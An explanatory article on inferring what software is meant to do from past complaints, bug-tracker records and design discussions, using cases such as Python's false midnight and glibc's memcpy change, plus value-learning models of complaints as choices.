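# Inferring Intended Behaviour from Past Complaints and Discussions

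## The records and what is inferred from them

Inferring intended behaviour from past complaints and discussions means working out what software is supposed to do from the bug reports, support tickets, forum posts and design chats that people left while building and using it. "Intended behaviour" has several senses, and a behaviour can be intended in one sense but not another. Programmers fall back on this inference when nobody wrote a full specification, or when the software has changed since one was written. Coding agents, AI systems that read and change a software project over many steps, now face the same task. The surviving material about a system is its record, and a single complaint or request within it is a report.

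The need is greatest when someone has to change a program after the people who wrote it have left. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory of the program. People who have it can explain what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why the code is written as it is, and how best to fit in a new demand. In one of his two cases, group B set out to extend a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, which group A had written. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and group A's advice. But in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and it overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted the mistakes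 at once. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory dissolves, and said that nobody can re-establish the theory from documents alone. He based this on two cases that he had seen himself or heard about from others, which is weak evidence for such a strong claim. His weaker claim, that reviving a dead program is costly at best and may produce a different theory from the original, is a more useful warning for anyone reading old reports. A newcomer can usually recover something from them but has nobody left to check it with.

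In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) calls part of this problem "intent debt", meaning the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI agents could consult. Storey describes a student team that stalled in week eight of a course because simple changes kept breaking things. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written down the reasons. Storey advises teams to record intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Practitioners report similar problems. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources, largely blog posts and online discussions, and found that gaps in understanding can build up unnoticed while code works and passes its tests, until someone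 has to change or explain it. They did not count how often this happens.

### Kinds of record

Seven kinds of record come up repeatedly in research on the subject. They differ in who writes them and for whom, which affects what a later reader can expect to find in them.

| Kind | Who writes it | For whom | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker entry | Users, testers, developers | The team that would do the work | Title, description, comments, and fields such as type, priority and status |
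| Support ticket or email | Customers, with replies from staff | The vendor's support staff | One person's problem, often with screenshots |
| App review | Users | Other users and the vendor | A short opinion, complaint or wish |
| Forum post | Users and developers | The community around the product | Questions, and ideas that nobody has agreed to act on |
| Design chat | Members of the team | One another | Daily coordination, with some options and arguments |
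| Code review | Colleagues of the person making a change | That person | Comments on particular lines |
| Commit message | The person making a change | Later developers | A line or more on what changed |

An issue tracker is a database where a project records defects and requests and how it settled each one. Montgomery (2025), in *Issue Tracking Ecosystems*, describes an entry as a set of named fields. The tracker logs the time and author of every change to a field, along with the values before and after, so a reader can follow an entry's history as well as see its final state. Montgomery, Lüders and colleagues (2026), in *Smells Depend on the Context*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 companies and note that teams define their own entry types, fields and workflows, so two teams using the same tool can hold entirely different data. For example, an empty priority field may be an oversight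 in one team but normal practice in another.

Much user feedback starts outside the tracker. *Unveiling the Life Cycle of User Feedback* (Li, Sihag and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 40 practitioners from 32 organisations. All 32 organisations relied on email, 25 on support channels, 12 on community forums and 8 on app reviews. Someone who emails support is probably a customer, whereas someone who posts on social media may never have used the product. Staff typically group similar messages into themes, and a theme that gains enough weight becomes a tracker entry. The person who writes that entry may therefore be summarising many people's problems without having had any of them.

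App reviews are the most uneven of these sources, since users often write them on a phone and without much care. Maalej, Biryuk and colleagues (2024), in *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback*, contrast a review that gives the phone model and software version with one that says only that the app keeps crashing. They also cite an estimate by Haering and colleagues that about 20% of the defects in app reviews may be missing from the issue tracker. Forums divide the material further, because a remark about what the software ought to do could end up in either the forum or the tracker. *GitHub Discussions* (2021) reports a survey of developers about a forum feature on GitHub, where many projects keep their code and trackers. One respondent wanted to move a constant stream of questions out of the tracker, and another complained that people often did not know which of the two to use.

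The reasons behind a change, known as its rationale, are harder to find than the change itself. They include its goal, the need for it and the alternatives the developers rejected. Alkadhi, Laţa and colleagues (2017), in *Rationale in Development Chat Messages*, read 8,702 chat messages from three student teams building apps for industrial partners. About 9% of the messages contained any rationale, and only 48% of the decisions in the chat came with an argument in their favour. Some of the missing discussion probably took place face to face; one developer suggested leaving a question for the meeting. Professional teams may behave differently, though they also discuss decisions in meetings.

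Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, traced the rationale for 63 commits (saved sets of code changes) in five Java projects. They searched commit messages, code comments, tracker entries, code reviews and pull requests (proposals to merge a change, with discussion attached). They found the goal for 61 commits, the need for 34 and any rejected alternative for 9. In one case, the commit message gave only the goal, which was to drop support for a network feature. Two tracker entries gave the reason, a fault in Android that could crash the program, and one of them also listed workarounds the developers had considered. The researchers had picked small, self-contained changes for which they expected to find reasons, so the share with a stated need may be lower in ordinary projects. But they left out chats and mailing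 lists, which may contain some of the missing reasons.

Programmers already search across records this way. In interviews for *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), many reviewers at one company opened the original tracker entry to learn why a colleague had made a change. One said that people differ in how much they care to write in a commit message.

### From filing to closing label

An imaginary shared calendar converts event times to each viewer's time zone. When someone in Berlin sets a call for 15:00, a colleague in New York sees it at 09:00. Of the calendar's 100,000 users, 90,000 are office users who rely on the conversion and 10,000 are travellers who dislike it. If a traveller in Berlin enters a New York breakfast as 09:00, the calendar shows it at 03:00 after they land. The designers have left, and no specification survives.

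Suppose this traveller files a report and selects "bug" as its type. Choosing a type already involves a view about intent. Google's documentation for its own tracker defines a bug as behaviour that differs from what should happen or from what the documentation describes, or as a product that does not work as expected. A feature request concerns a product that works as intended but could be better.

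The report then waits for triage, in which a team decides what to do with each new entry. The team behind ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system, has published its stages. An entry starts as "New". If it lacks detail, the team sends it back to the reporter and may close it if the reporter doesn't answer. Once the team accepts an entry as legitimate, they assign it to a contributor. After a repair the status becomes "Fixed", then "Fixed (verified)" once tests on an official build confirm the result. In practice entries skip stages and the team catches up in periodic sweeps, so a status can be out of date. Microsoft's *Define, capture, triage, and manage bugs in Azure Boards* recommends regular triage meetings, run by the project owner, with team leads, business analysts and other stakeholders who can speak about project risks. Our traveller is also a stakeholder, since the term covers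 anyone who builds, pays for, uses or is affected by a system, but is unlikely to attend these meetings.

If the team decides to leave the conversion alone, the wording of the closing label depends on the tracker:

- On a ChromeOS bug report, "Won't Fix (Intended behavior)" means that the team has judged the behaviour correct. On a feature request the same label means that the team will not build the feature.
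- At Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, INVALID means that the problem is not a bug. WONTFIX means that it is a bug and that nobody will ever fix it.
- Microsoft offers "As Designed" for a feature that works as its designers planned. "Deferred" puts a repair off until the next release.

"Won't fix" can thus mean in one tracker that the fault is real and in another that there is no fault. Trackers also differ in who can make such decisions. An old Mozilla guide, *What to do and what not to do in Bugzilla*, reserved the WONTFIX decision for the owners of a module (one part of the code) and their designated peers. Under GitHub's *Closing an issue*, the person who opened an entry can close it, as can the project's owners and certain collaborators. A closed entry on GitHub may therefore mean that a maintainer ruled on it, or only that the reporter gave up.

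People do not always use labels as the documentation defines them. Mozilla user jruderman pointed out in *"A Bug's Life Cycle" is misleading about WORKSFORME vs FIXED* that WORKSFORME officially meant that nobody could reproduce the bug, but people also applied it to bugs that had clearly existed and then disappeared for unknown reasons. Users sometimes dispute a team's verdict. On Google's public tracker, one person filed a new entry asking the team to reopen a report it had closed as intended behaviour, citing the many comments posted since. Microsoft advises teams to explain in the discussion why they closed a bug. When a team has done so, its explanation is usually better evidence of intent than the label.

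### Two fields that study the inference

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do. A requirement is a statement of something the system must do or a condition it must meet. Montgomery divides the work into five phases: gathering requirements from stakeholders, analysing them until the parties agree, writing them down, checking them, and managing them as they change. Analysts check both whether the written requirements describe the system people want and whether the finished system meets them. Traditionally, analysts wrote a specification in advance, sometimes hundreds of pages long. For long-lived software, much of the work now happens in the issue tracker, where users report defects and make requests about an existing product. Requirements mining, the extraction of requirements from existing text, usually by machine, developed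 around this material.

Value learning is research on inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices and words. Its best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much a person wants them, and a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes how someone acts and looks for a reward function under which those actions would make sense. If a traveller corrects every appointment by hand after each flight, a reward function that favours keeping appointments at fixed local times explains the effort better than one that favours converting them to the new time zone. Many reward functions will fit the same behaviour, so the method also needs an assumption about how people choose. Filing a complaint is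 also a choice, and researchers can model it in the same way.

### The chain from wish to reading

Any inference from an old report to intended behaviour depends on a chain of events. Someone wanted something from the software, got it or didn't, and decided to say so. Their comment was recorded, and much later someone else read it.

Each link can fail. The traveller may want only to turn up on time, with no opinion about time zones and no particular change to the program in mind. A user may blame the calendar when the phone is set to the wrong zone. Users are more likely to write in if they are annoyed, have spare time and hope for an answer, and office users have little reason to write in about a conversion that works. A support agent recording the complaint may shorten "my New York breakfast moved to three in the morning" to "wrong time shown". A later reader may think "won't fix" means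 the team considers the conversion correct, when the team meant only that it had no time. That reader, whether an engineer or a coding agent, could also find many complaints about the conversion and almost no praise for it, and remove a feature that nine in ten users depend on.

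## What "intended behaviour" can mean

Whether removing the calendar's time conversion would go against its intended behaviour depends on whose intention counts and as of what date. People arguing over old reports use "intended behaviour" in at least four senses, often without saying which.

| Sense | A behaviour is intended if | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | The people who built the system had it in mind | Design chats, commit messages, the designers' memories |
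| Documented | The makers promise it in a manual, help page or standard | The text in force at the time |
| Relied on | People or programs now depend on it | Code that uses it, complaints after it changes |
| Informed wish | Stakeholders would want it if they understood what it does, what else is possible and what each option costs | Reasons people give, and what they choose after seeing alternatives |

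Suppose the calendar's designers added the conversion so that colleagues in different cities could join the same call, and never thought about travel. Their help page promised that events appear in the viewer's local time. A payroll clerk in Berlin sets a monthly reminder for midnight, which appears in New York at 18:00 the day before, and staff there have come to rely on it as an early warning, though nobody designed or documented it as one. Office users and travellers might both welcome a switch that pins an event to a fixed local time if someone showed them one, but the designers never thought of it, and nobody relies on it because it doesn't exist.

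People can expect a behaviour without relying on it. A traveller may expect the calendar to keep breakfast at 09:00, but it has never done that, so a change can't take that behaviour away. An informed wish is the hardest of the four to establish because it concerns what people would want under conditions that may never arise, and because stakeholders want different things.

Whether a complaint counts as a bug report or a feature request depends on which sense of "intended behaviour" is used. If an update stopped the reminder from reaching New York the evening before, staff there would report a bug, but a developer who knew only the original design could reasonably classify their complaint as a feature request.

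### Midnight in Python

In the programming language Python, any value can be the condition of an "if" statement. Zero, empty text and None (a marker for a missing value) count as false, and most other values count as true. Programmers use this as a shortcut to check whether someone has filled in a field. Wecker (2012) used it to replace a missing start time with a default, and reported that it also replaced midnight, because Python counted 00:00:00 as false and 00:00:01 as true.

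Several Python developers replied to the report. R. David Murray wondered whether the behaviour was deliberate or accidental. Georg Brandl inferred from the code that it was deliberate, because every time would have been true unless someone had written a method that gave times a truth value. Alexander Belopolsky remembered a discussion but had no reference for it. Then Tim Peters quoted the manual, which stated the rule. Wecker had read those pages looking for that statement and missed it. Wecker accepted the answer, and Peters closed the report as "invalid" 45 minutes after it was filed.

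The designed and documented senses agreed, but the complaints continued. That November Danilo Bargen described a web form for opening hours that rejected a business open from 12:00 to 00:00, because the code treated midnight as a missing closing time. In 2014 Shai Berger argued that midnight is not a zero in any useful sense, since Python offers no way to add or multiply times. Belopolsky replied that every developer who had commented thought the report invalid, and referred Berger to a mailing list. Berger (2014) made the case there in *Please reconsider the Boolean evaluation of midnight*, and the developer Alyssa Coghlan reopened the report later that day.

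In a 2012 discussion, Coghlan blamed this kind of bug on programmers who used the shortcut to test for None. Pitrou (2012), in *bool(datetime.time(0, 0))*, replied that if Python's developers didn't want people to rely on a truth value, they wouldn't have defined one. By 2014 Coghlan had changed sides, and thought the rule turned a harmless lapse of style into a fault that appeared only at one moment of the day.

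Coghlan, posting as ncoghlan (2014), listed the arguments on both sides and admitted to bias. Defenders of the rule pointed to the manual, the work of updating code that relied on the rule, and the designers' original reason for it, which was to leave room for arithmetic that wraps round at midnight. Nobody had added that arithmetic since, although Murray said he had wanted it for a program the month before. Those who wanted a change replied that times did not behave like numbers in any other way.

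They also had a new finding from Donald Stufft, who had tested times that carry a time zone and found that the false one was often not local midnight. Python converted the local time to minutes, subtracted the zone's UTC offset in minutes, and treated the time as false if the result was zero. Brisbane is ten hours ahead of UTC, the world's reference time, so 10:00 there gives 600 − 600 = 0 and is false. In a zone five hours behind UTC, the offset is −300, so the result is the local time plus 300 minutes, which is never zero, and no time of day is false. The manual had always included this formula, but it is hard to believe that anybody wanted these results.

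There was little evidence that people relied on the rule. Belopolsky offered a few lines of code that used it to count midnight as part of the previous day, but Stufft called the example contrived. Someone else had a simulation that depended on the rule. A message in *bool(datetime.time(0, 0))* had already pointed out that searching existing code for more examples would be difficult, because code that tests a time for truth looks the same whether the programmer meant to check for midnight or made Wecker's mistake.

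Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, had written in 2012 that, given what he then knew about common usage, he would not design it this way today. *bool(datetime.time(0, 0))* (2012) preserves the remark and a reply that it was too late to change. Stufft's *RFE* (2014) reports that van Rossum now thought the rule a nuisance that few people had relied on, and was willing to break it in version 3.5, perhaps after a thorough search for code that used it. The change went in, and every time value has counted as true since 3.5, as zerokspot's *that time is a lie* (2015) notes. The case for change rested on what programmers would want and on van Rossum's guess that few of them would lose anything. Nobody had shown that Peters was wrong about the design or the manual.

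### Flash audio and a faster memcpy

Reliance mattered much more in a dispute over glibc, the library of basic routines that most Linux programs use. In *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*, JCHuynh (2010) reported terrible sound on a music site after moving to Fedora 14, a release of the Linux system that Red Hat sponsors. The site used Flash, Adobe's browser plug-in for audio and video. Under "expected results", JCHuynh wrote only that the sound should be as good as on Fedora 13.

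Finding the cause took over five weeks. Michael Young tried different versions of glibc until he found the first release that spoiled the sound. Sitsofe Wheeler noticed that the release's list of changes included a faster version of memcpy, a routine that copies a block of bytes from one place in memory to another. Wheeler then used a debugging tool and found that Flash was calling memcpy to copy between overlapping regions of memory. The C language standard leaves the result of this undefined and provides another routine, memmove, for overlapping copies.

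Wheeler's trace shows Flash copying 1,280 bytes to an address 1,024 bytes lower in memory, so the first 256 bytes of the source were also the last 256 bytes of the destination. A copy that starts at the first byte reads those 256 bytes before overwriting them, and the result is correct. The new memcpy could start at the last byte instead, which overwrites the 256 bytes before reading them and corrupts a fifth of the copied block.

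Andreas Schwab, the Red Hat engineer responsible for the report, closed it as NOTABUG and told people to take it up with Adobe. He and his colleague Jakub Jelinek relied on the documented sense of "intended behaviour". Jelinek cited the C standard, several later standards and the Linux manual, and said that glibc's promise to keep old programs working covers only those that are correctly written. LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs* (2010) made the same argument and blamed developers who had ignored the rule.

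Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and had the same sound problem, argued for preserving behaviour that people rely on. He wrote that kernel developers try to keep even unintended side effects that people depend on, unless they have a major reason not to. He also appealed to what users would want, which is for Flash to work, regardless of whose fault the problem is. Andre Robatino replied that workarounds would only make companies like Adobe slower to fix their own software.

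Commenters on both sides cited books co-written by Brian Kernighan. One cited the standard book on C for the rule against overlapping copies. Another cited a later book, in which Kernighan and Rob Pike wrote that C should have had a single routine that is always correct.

The standard did not settle which version of memcpy was right, because both complied with it. "Undefined" means that the library may do anything with an overlapping copy, so the standard permitted the garbled sound, but that doesn't show that anyone intended it. People therefore argued about whether the new version's benefits justified the damage. Torvalds timed copies of the size in the trace and found his own simple routine slightly faster when the data was already in the processor's fast memory. When it wasn't, his routine was faster in six runs out of ten, which he called noise. Ma Ling, one of the engineers behind the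 change, reported that copying backwards avoided a delay in some processors and made copies of up to 127 bytes as much as twice as fast.

These measurements conflict less than they seem to. Ling's measurements concern the direction of copying, whereas Torvalds mainly wanted memcpy to check for overlap first and pick a safe direction, which he estimated would take about two extra instructions. A routine can make this check and still copy backwards when that is faster. Nobody in the thread measured a substantial slowdown from the check itself, so Torvalds had the stronger argument about speed.

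Others tried to get Fedora to overrule the maintainers. In *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, a request to Fedora's steering committee, jwrdegoede accepted that the maintainers were technically right but argued that this did not help users. The committee asked the maintainers to reconsider but declined to force them.

In *Strange beeping sound when viewing flash video*, Torvalds (2011) then took the complaint to glibc's developers. One of them, Ulrich Drepper, harshly criticized programmers who misuse memcpy but proposed a compromise. Programs built against older versions of glibc would get a memcpy that handles overlap safely, and newly built programs would get the fast one. He merged a patch that did this in April 2011. Torvalds agreed that it fixed what the change had broken, but objected that the new memcpy still behaved differently on different processors, so a program could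 pass its developer's tests and still fail on a user's machine. Red Hat's bug report is now marked as closed with the label ERRATA, which means that a fix was released in an update. Adobe corrected Flash that summer.

### How often a "bug" is a bug

Much of the quarrel over memcpy was about the word "bug". In an issue tracker, people have to label every entry as a bug or as something else. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked how well these labels matched the work that followed, using 7,401 reports that the developers of five open-source Java projects had closed as fixed. Herzig read every report and its comments, and also read the code changes when the problem was still unclear. He used fixed rules to sort the reports into bugs, feature requests, improvements, documentation, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and other work.

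Herzig thought 3,093 reports were mislabelled, and Just then classified these without seeing Herzig's new categories. They disagreed on 340 and settled those together. The paper gives their agreement as 94%, but its counts work out at 89%. Nobody rechecked the reports that Herzig had judged correctly labelled, so the researchers treat the mislabelling rates they report as a minimum.

Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else:

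- 13.0% were other work, such as tests, code clean-ups and compatibility fixes
- 9.0% were improvements to existing functions
- 5.1% were documentation problems
- 3.9% were new features
- 2.8% were refactoring

The share ranged from 25% in one project to 41% in another. Only 2.8% of the reports filed as feature requests turned out to be bugs. Herzig and colleagues suspect that users call any problem a bug, that many trackers select "bug" by default, and that developers have little reason to correct the type after dealing with the problem.

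The exact figure depends on the rules. Under one rule, a request to bring an existing function into line with its specification or documentation counts as an improvement. Google's definition of a bug includes behaviour that differs from the documentation, so the same request would count as a bug. The researchers acknowledge that other rules would give different results. They also doubt that the figures apply to companies, which may enforce stricter filing.

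In one of their examples, a user of the web server Tomcat reported as a bug that the program ignored a setting. The user was right according to the manual at the time, but the developers decided that the program was correct and closed the report by changing the spelling of the setting's name in the manual to match.

The type field therefore mostly records how the reporter saw the problem when filing it. The developers' decision to act on a report is more informative about intent, because in all 7,401 cases they accepted that something should change, whether or not they called it a bug. The study left out every report that developers had turned down, so it can't show how reliable labels such as "by design" are.

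### From "closed as by design" to "intended"

People often argue that because a team closed a report as by design, the behaviour is intended. This takes several things for granted.

Closing a report as NOTABUG can mean that whoever closed it judged the behaviour correct. Schwab meant that the fault lay in Flash, and nobody in the thread thought that music should sound distorted. A reader who applied the label to the symptom in the title would wrongly conclude that the distortion was intended.

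The person who closed the report must also have known what the designers intended. In the midnight case the developers turned out to be right, but at the time they had only an inference from the code, an unsupported memory and a sentence in the manual. Brandl was right to infer that someone had written the method on purpose, but that didn't show why, and the reason did not appear in the report until two years later.

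Even a well-informed answer may not cover the case in the complaint, because designers choose general rules and rarely work through every consequence. Python's designers chose to treat midnight as a zero, which made 10:00 in Brisbane false because it is midnight UTC. That outcome was "by design" only in a loose sense.

Intended behaviour can also change over time. Python's developers reopened an "invalid" report after two years, and Red Hat changed a report's resolution from NOTABUG to ERRATA within a year. Someone who had read only the messages of February 2012 would have understood the design of Python's time objects but wrongly predicted their behaviour in version 3.5.

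A "by design" label can't establish what the software should do now, even when it correctly records what the designers had in mind. Van Rossum accepted that Python's treatment of midnight as false was part of the design and still came to favour removing it. Closing a complaint as "by design" is good evidence of what the designers intended at that date if the person closing it gives a reason and was in a position to know it. It is much weaker evidence of what stakeholders would want, particularly when complaints keep arriving afterwards.

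### From "users depend on it" to "intended"

The opposite argument is that a behaviour is intended because people depend on it. This first requires evidence that they do, which was strong for memcpy. The sound improved when Young put the old glibc back, and another user traced similar trouble to an old plug-in for playing MP3 files. When Felipe Contreras ran Fedora with a version of memcpy that stopped any program that made an overlapping copy, two of the system's own components crashed. For false midnight, the thread had only Belopolsky's few lines and one simulation.

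What people depend on is also easy to misidentify. Flash's listeners needed clean sound and did not care about the order in which a library copies bytes. Torvalds fixed the sound with a replacement memcpy that always copied upwards, Ray Strode with a script that made Flash call memmove, and Adobe eventually by repairing Flash. Only Torvalds's fix restored the old way of copying, so the listeners' need for clean sound was not evidence that memcpy in particular had to stay as it was.

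Programs can also depend on conflicting behaviours, in which case a library cannot keep everything people depend on. A commenter called Uno noted that a programmer could write "abc" at the start of a stretch of memory and then use an overlapping memcpy to repeat it all the way along. This works only if the copy runs upwards and picks up letters it has just written. If glibc's developers had made memcpy identical to memmove, as Torvalds wanted, Flash would have worked again, but any program that used the trick would have broken. Uno gave no example of such a program, so this conflict is hypothetical.

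Even if the dependence is real, specific and free of conflict, that doesn't show that the behaviour is intended or should stay for good. David Schwartz, who joined the thread in 2017, argued that the breakage had done some good because it led developers to find and fix several misuses of memcpy. Otherwise, he argued, the mistake would have spread until a later change broke even more. Torvalds's rule for the kernel also allows exceptions. Dependence does show that a change will hurt someone, which is a reason to warn people, delay the change or provide a way round it. Drepper's compromise kept existing programs working without accepting overlapping copies as a proper use of memcpy, and newly built software got only what the standard promised.

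## What a complaint shows about what someone wants

Complaints are mainly evidence for the informed-wish sense of intended behaviour, because the people who write them seldom know what the designers had in mind. To infer the wish behind a complaint, such as the traveller's wish that a New York breakfast stay at 09:00, a reader needs some account of why people complain. Value learning has a general account, which researchers built for robots, that treats whatever a person does in response to a machine as a choice among options.

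### Complaining as a choice

A person can teach a robot by demonstrating a task, comparing two routes, pushing its arm aside, giving an instruction or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one model covers all of these. In each case, the person tends to choose an option that leads to behaviour they like.

Anyone using the model has to supply a choice set and a grounding. The choice set is the list of options the person is assumed to have had. The grounding is the assumed link between each option and the robot behaviour it stands for. The model needs a grounding because a reward function scores what the robot does, and the person's feedback may not be robot behaviour. For example, a function that scores routes across a room can't score the sentence "avoid the rug" until someone works out which routes the sentence allows.

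The model then gives the chance of each choice:

P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

- C is the choice set, and c is the option the person took.
- ψ is the grounding, so ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c leads to.
- r is the person's reward function, so r(ψ(c)) is how much they want that behaviour.
- β measures how reliably the person picks what suits them. At 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option.
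- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each option's weight by the total for all the options in C gives P(c | r, C), the probability that someone with reward function r picks c from C.

With β = 1, an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If an option could lead to several behaviours, the model uses the average reward across them.

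Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that people settle for a good enough option and on average fall short of the best by some fixed amount. The formula gives the pattern of choice that fits this description and assumes nothing further. This argument makes the formula a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

Reading a choice backwards takes Bayes' rule:

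P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

Here P(r) is how likely the reader thought reward function r was before seeing the choice c, and P(r | c) is how likely the reader thinks it is afterwards.

The option a person didn't take can matter a lot when inferring what they want. For example, a person watching a robot can press its off switch, which makes it stand still from then on, or do nothing, which lets it continue along its planned route. If the person presses the switch, the robot can infer that standing still was probably better than carrying on, because the person could have let it continue.

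A traveller who finds the breakfast moved can likewise write in or do nothing, which leaves the calendar as it is. Writing in may get it fixed, but it takes time and effort, whereas pressing a switch takes almost none. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that their model could weigh the reward against the person's effort, and any sensible model of a complaint has to do this.

### One complaint in numbers

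Suppose some travellers are badly harmed because they miss meetings, and a fix is worth 5 to each of them. Others are mildly harmed because they only find the display odd, and a fix is worth 1 to each of them. Before reading anything, the reader assigns a probability of 0.2 to a traveller being badly harmed and 0.8 to their being mildly harmed. Writing a complaint subtracts 3 from a traveller's score, silence scores 0, β is 1, and for now every complaint leads to a fix.

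For a badly harmed traveller, writing a complaint scores 5 − 3 = 2. The weights are exp(2) = 7.39 for writing and exp(0) = 1 for silence, so the chance of a complaint is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. For a mildly harmed traveller, writing a complaint scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the same steps give a chance of 0.12.

The probability that a traveller is badly harmed and complains is 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176, and the probability that a traveller is mildly harmed and complains is 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096. If a traveller complains, the chance that they are badly harmed therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.176 ÷ (0.176 + 0.096), or about 0.65.

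The result depends heavily on what it costs to write:

| Cost of writing | Chance that a badly harmed user writes | Chance that a mildly harmed user writes | Chance that a complainant is badly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

Making it harder to complain deters mildly harmed people far more than badly harmed people, so each complaint is stronger evidence of serious harm. With these values, the last column cannot exceed about 0.93, however awkward the form. But at a difficulty of 5, half of the badly harmed people say nothing. The same formula can also estimate what their silence means.

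The effort of complaining varies between people as well as between forms. A developer who already has an account and files reports every week may need almost no effort, and a complaint from that developer should raise the reader's estimate only from 0.2 to about 0.25. Someone who registered, reproduced the fault and attached screenshots probably put in a good deal more effort.

What we can infer from a complaint also depends on how likely travellers think a fix is. If they expect only a 50% chance, writing is worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 to the badly harmed and 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 to the mildly harmed. Both groups complain less, yet the chance that a complainant is badly harmed falls to 0.55. If writing took more effort, both scores would drop by the same amount and stay 4 apart, whereas doubt about the fix halves the gap. So if a project has a reputation for ignoring its users, rare complaints aren't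 necessarily serious.

Nobody has measured β for people who file bug reports, and the result depends heavily on it. If the effort of writing is 3 and a complaint is certain to bring a fix, the chance that a complainant is badly harmed is 0.40 when β is 0.5 and 0.93 when β is 2. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value and effort, so a reader can't tell from one complaint whether the writer cares more or chooses more carefully. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which circumstances make a complaint stronger evidence than for measuring how strong a particular complaint is as evidence.

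A second message from the same traveller would raise the probability from 0.65 to 0.93 if the two messages were independent given what the traveller wants. Jeon and colleagues make this assumption when they combine several signals. The messages probably aren't independent, because someone who finds writing easy is more likely to send both. Combining messages from several travellers is also difficult, because the travellers may want different things.

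People also choose how to complain. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either switch a robot off or push it onto another route. When every available push led through lava, the person switched the robot off, and a robot that took the rejected pushes into account became more confident that lava was bad. But when the simulated person chose between the two methods at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate drew badly wrong conclusions. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping that assumption for people who are bad at choosing between methods. People on GitHub may not know whether to post in the forum or the tracker, so it would be unwise to infer much from where they posted.

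### The problem and the requested remedy

A traveller might describe a problem ("my New York breakfast moved to 03:00") or ask for a remedy ("stop converting my times"). Both messages may come from the same annoyance, but they need to be linked to the intended behaviour in different ways.

Many changes would solve the breakfast problem. The calendar could let people pin an event to a fixed local time, ask after each flight what to do, or stop converting times altogether. A literal reading gives equal weight to every behaviour that fits the words, which can lead to serious mistakes. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. Someone who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one, so the robot should rule out that reading. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. The model does it without an extra rule because it compares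 what the person said with what they could have said. Similarly, deleting the traveller's events would stop breakfast from moving, but nobody would read the complaint as a request for that.

Knowing what behaviour the person expected narrows the possibilities further. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so they interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. Many bug report forms include a field for the expected result, which gives the reader this information directly. In the Flash case, the request for sound as good as on Fedora 13 set a clear standard for a repair but did not specify which program should change.

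A requested remedy looks more precise than a complaint, but the person may have had only a few situations in mind when they chose it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for engineers who write reward functions. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she writes a reward function that works well on test maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered, and may drive into it if it takes her function literally.

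Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function Alice wrote as a proxy, or stand-in, for her true reward function. They assume that the more a proxy leads to behaviour the designer wants in the training environment, the more likely the designer is to write it. Alice's test maps had no lava, so a function that penalised lava would have done just as well on them as one that ignored it. Her choice therefore gives no information about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava, and the robot should stay unsure.

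They tested the idea on simulated maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. Their robot worked out which reward functions were plausible given Alice's proxy and planned for the worst of them. It reliably avoided the lava when it had a simple marker for each type of terrain, but did less well when it first had to sort the terrain using a classifier trained without examples of lava.

A feature request can be read in the same way. Suppose the traveller could ask the makers to turn off conversion for all events or just for personal ones, and chooses all events. The reader considers two goals equally likely. Under one, the traveller wants calls converted but not personal events. Under the other, the traveller wants nothing converted. Getting breakfast right is worth 5 under either goal, and getting calls right is worth 4.

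If the traveller was thinking only about breakfast, both requests score 5 under both goals, so the traveller is equally likely to make either one and the reader's estimate stays at 0.5. If the traveller was also thinking about calls, someone who wanted them converted would score 5 from the broader request and 9 from the narrower one, so they would make the broader request only about 2% of the time. Someone who wanted nothing converted would make it about 98% of the time. After seeing the broader request, the reader would now estimate a 0.98 chance that the traveller wants nothing converted. A mention of calls elsewhere in the report may matter more than how firmly the traveller states the request.

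People can also want things they have no way of asking for. Someone who has never seen a calendar that can pin events is unlikely to request a pin, even if it would suit them better than anything they do request. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows for this by letting the set of possible true reward functions differ from the set of proxies.

A requested remedy can still save a team a good deal of work when the person asking has traced the fault, as Wheeler did in the Flash case. But it is usually best to treat a remedy as evidence of a problem, plus one suggestion for solving it.

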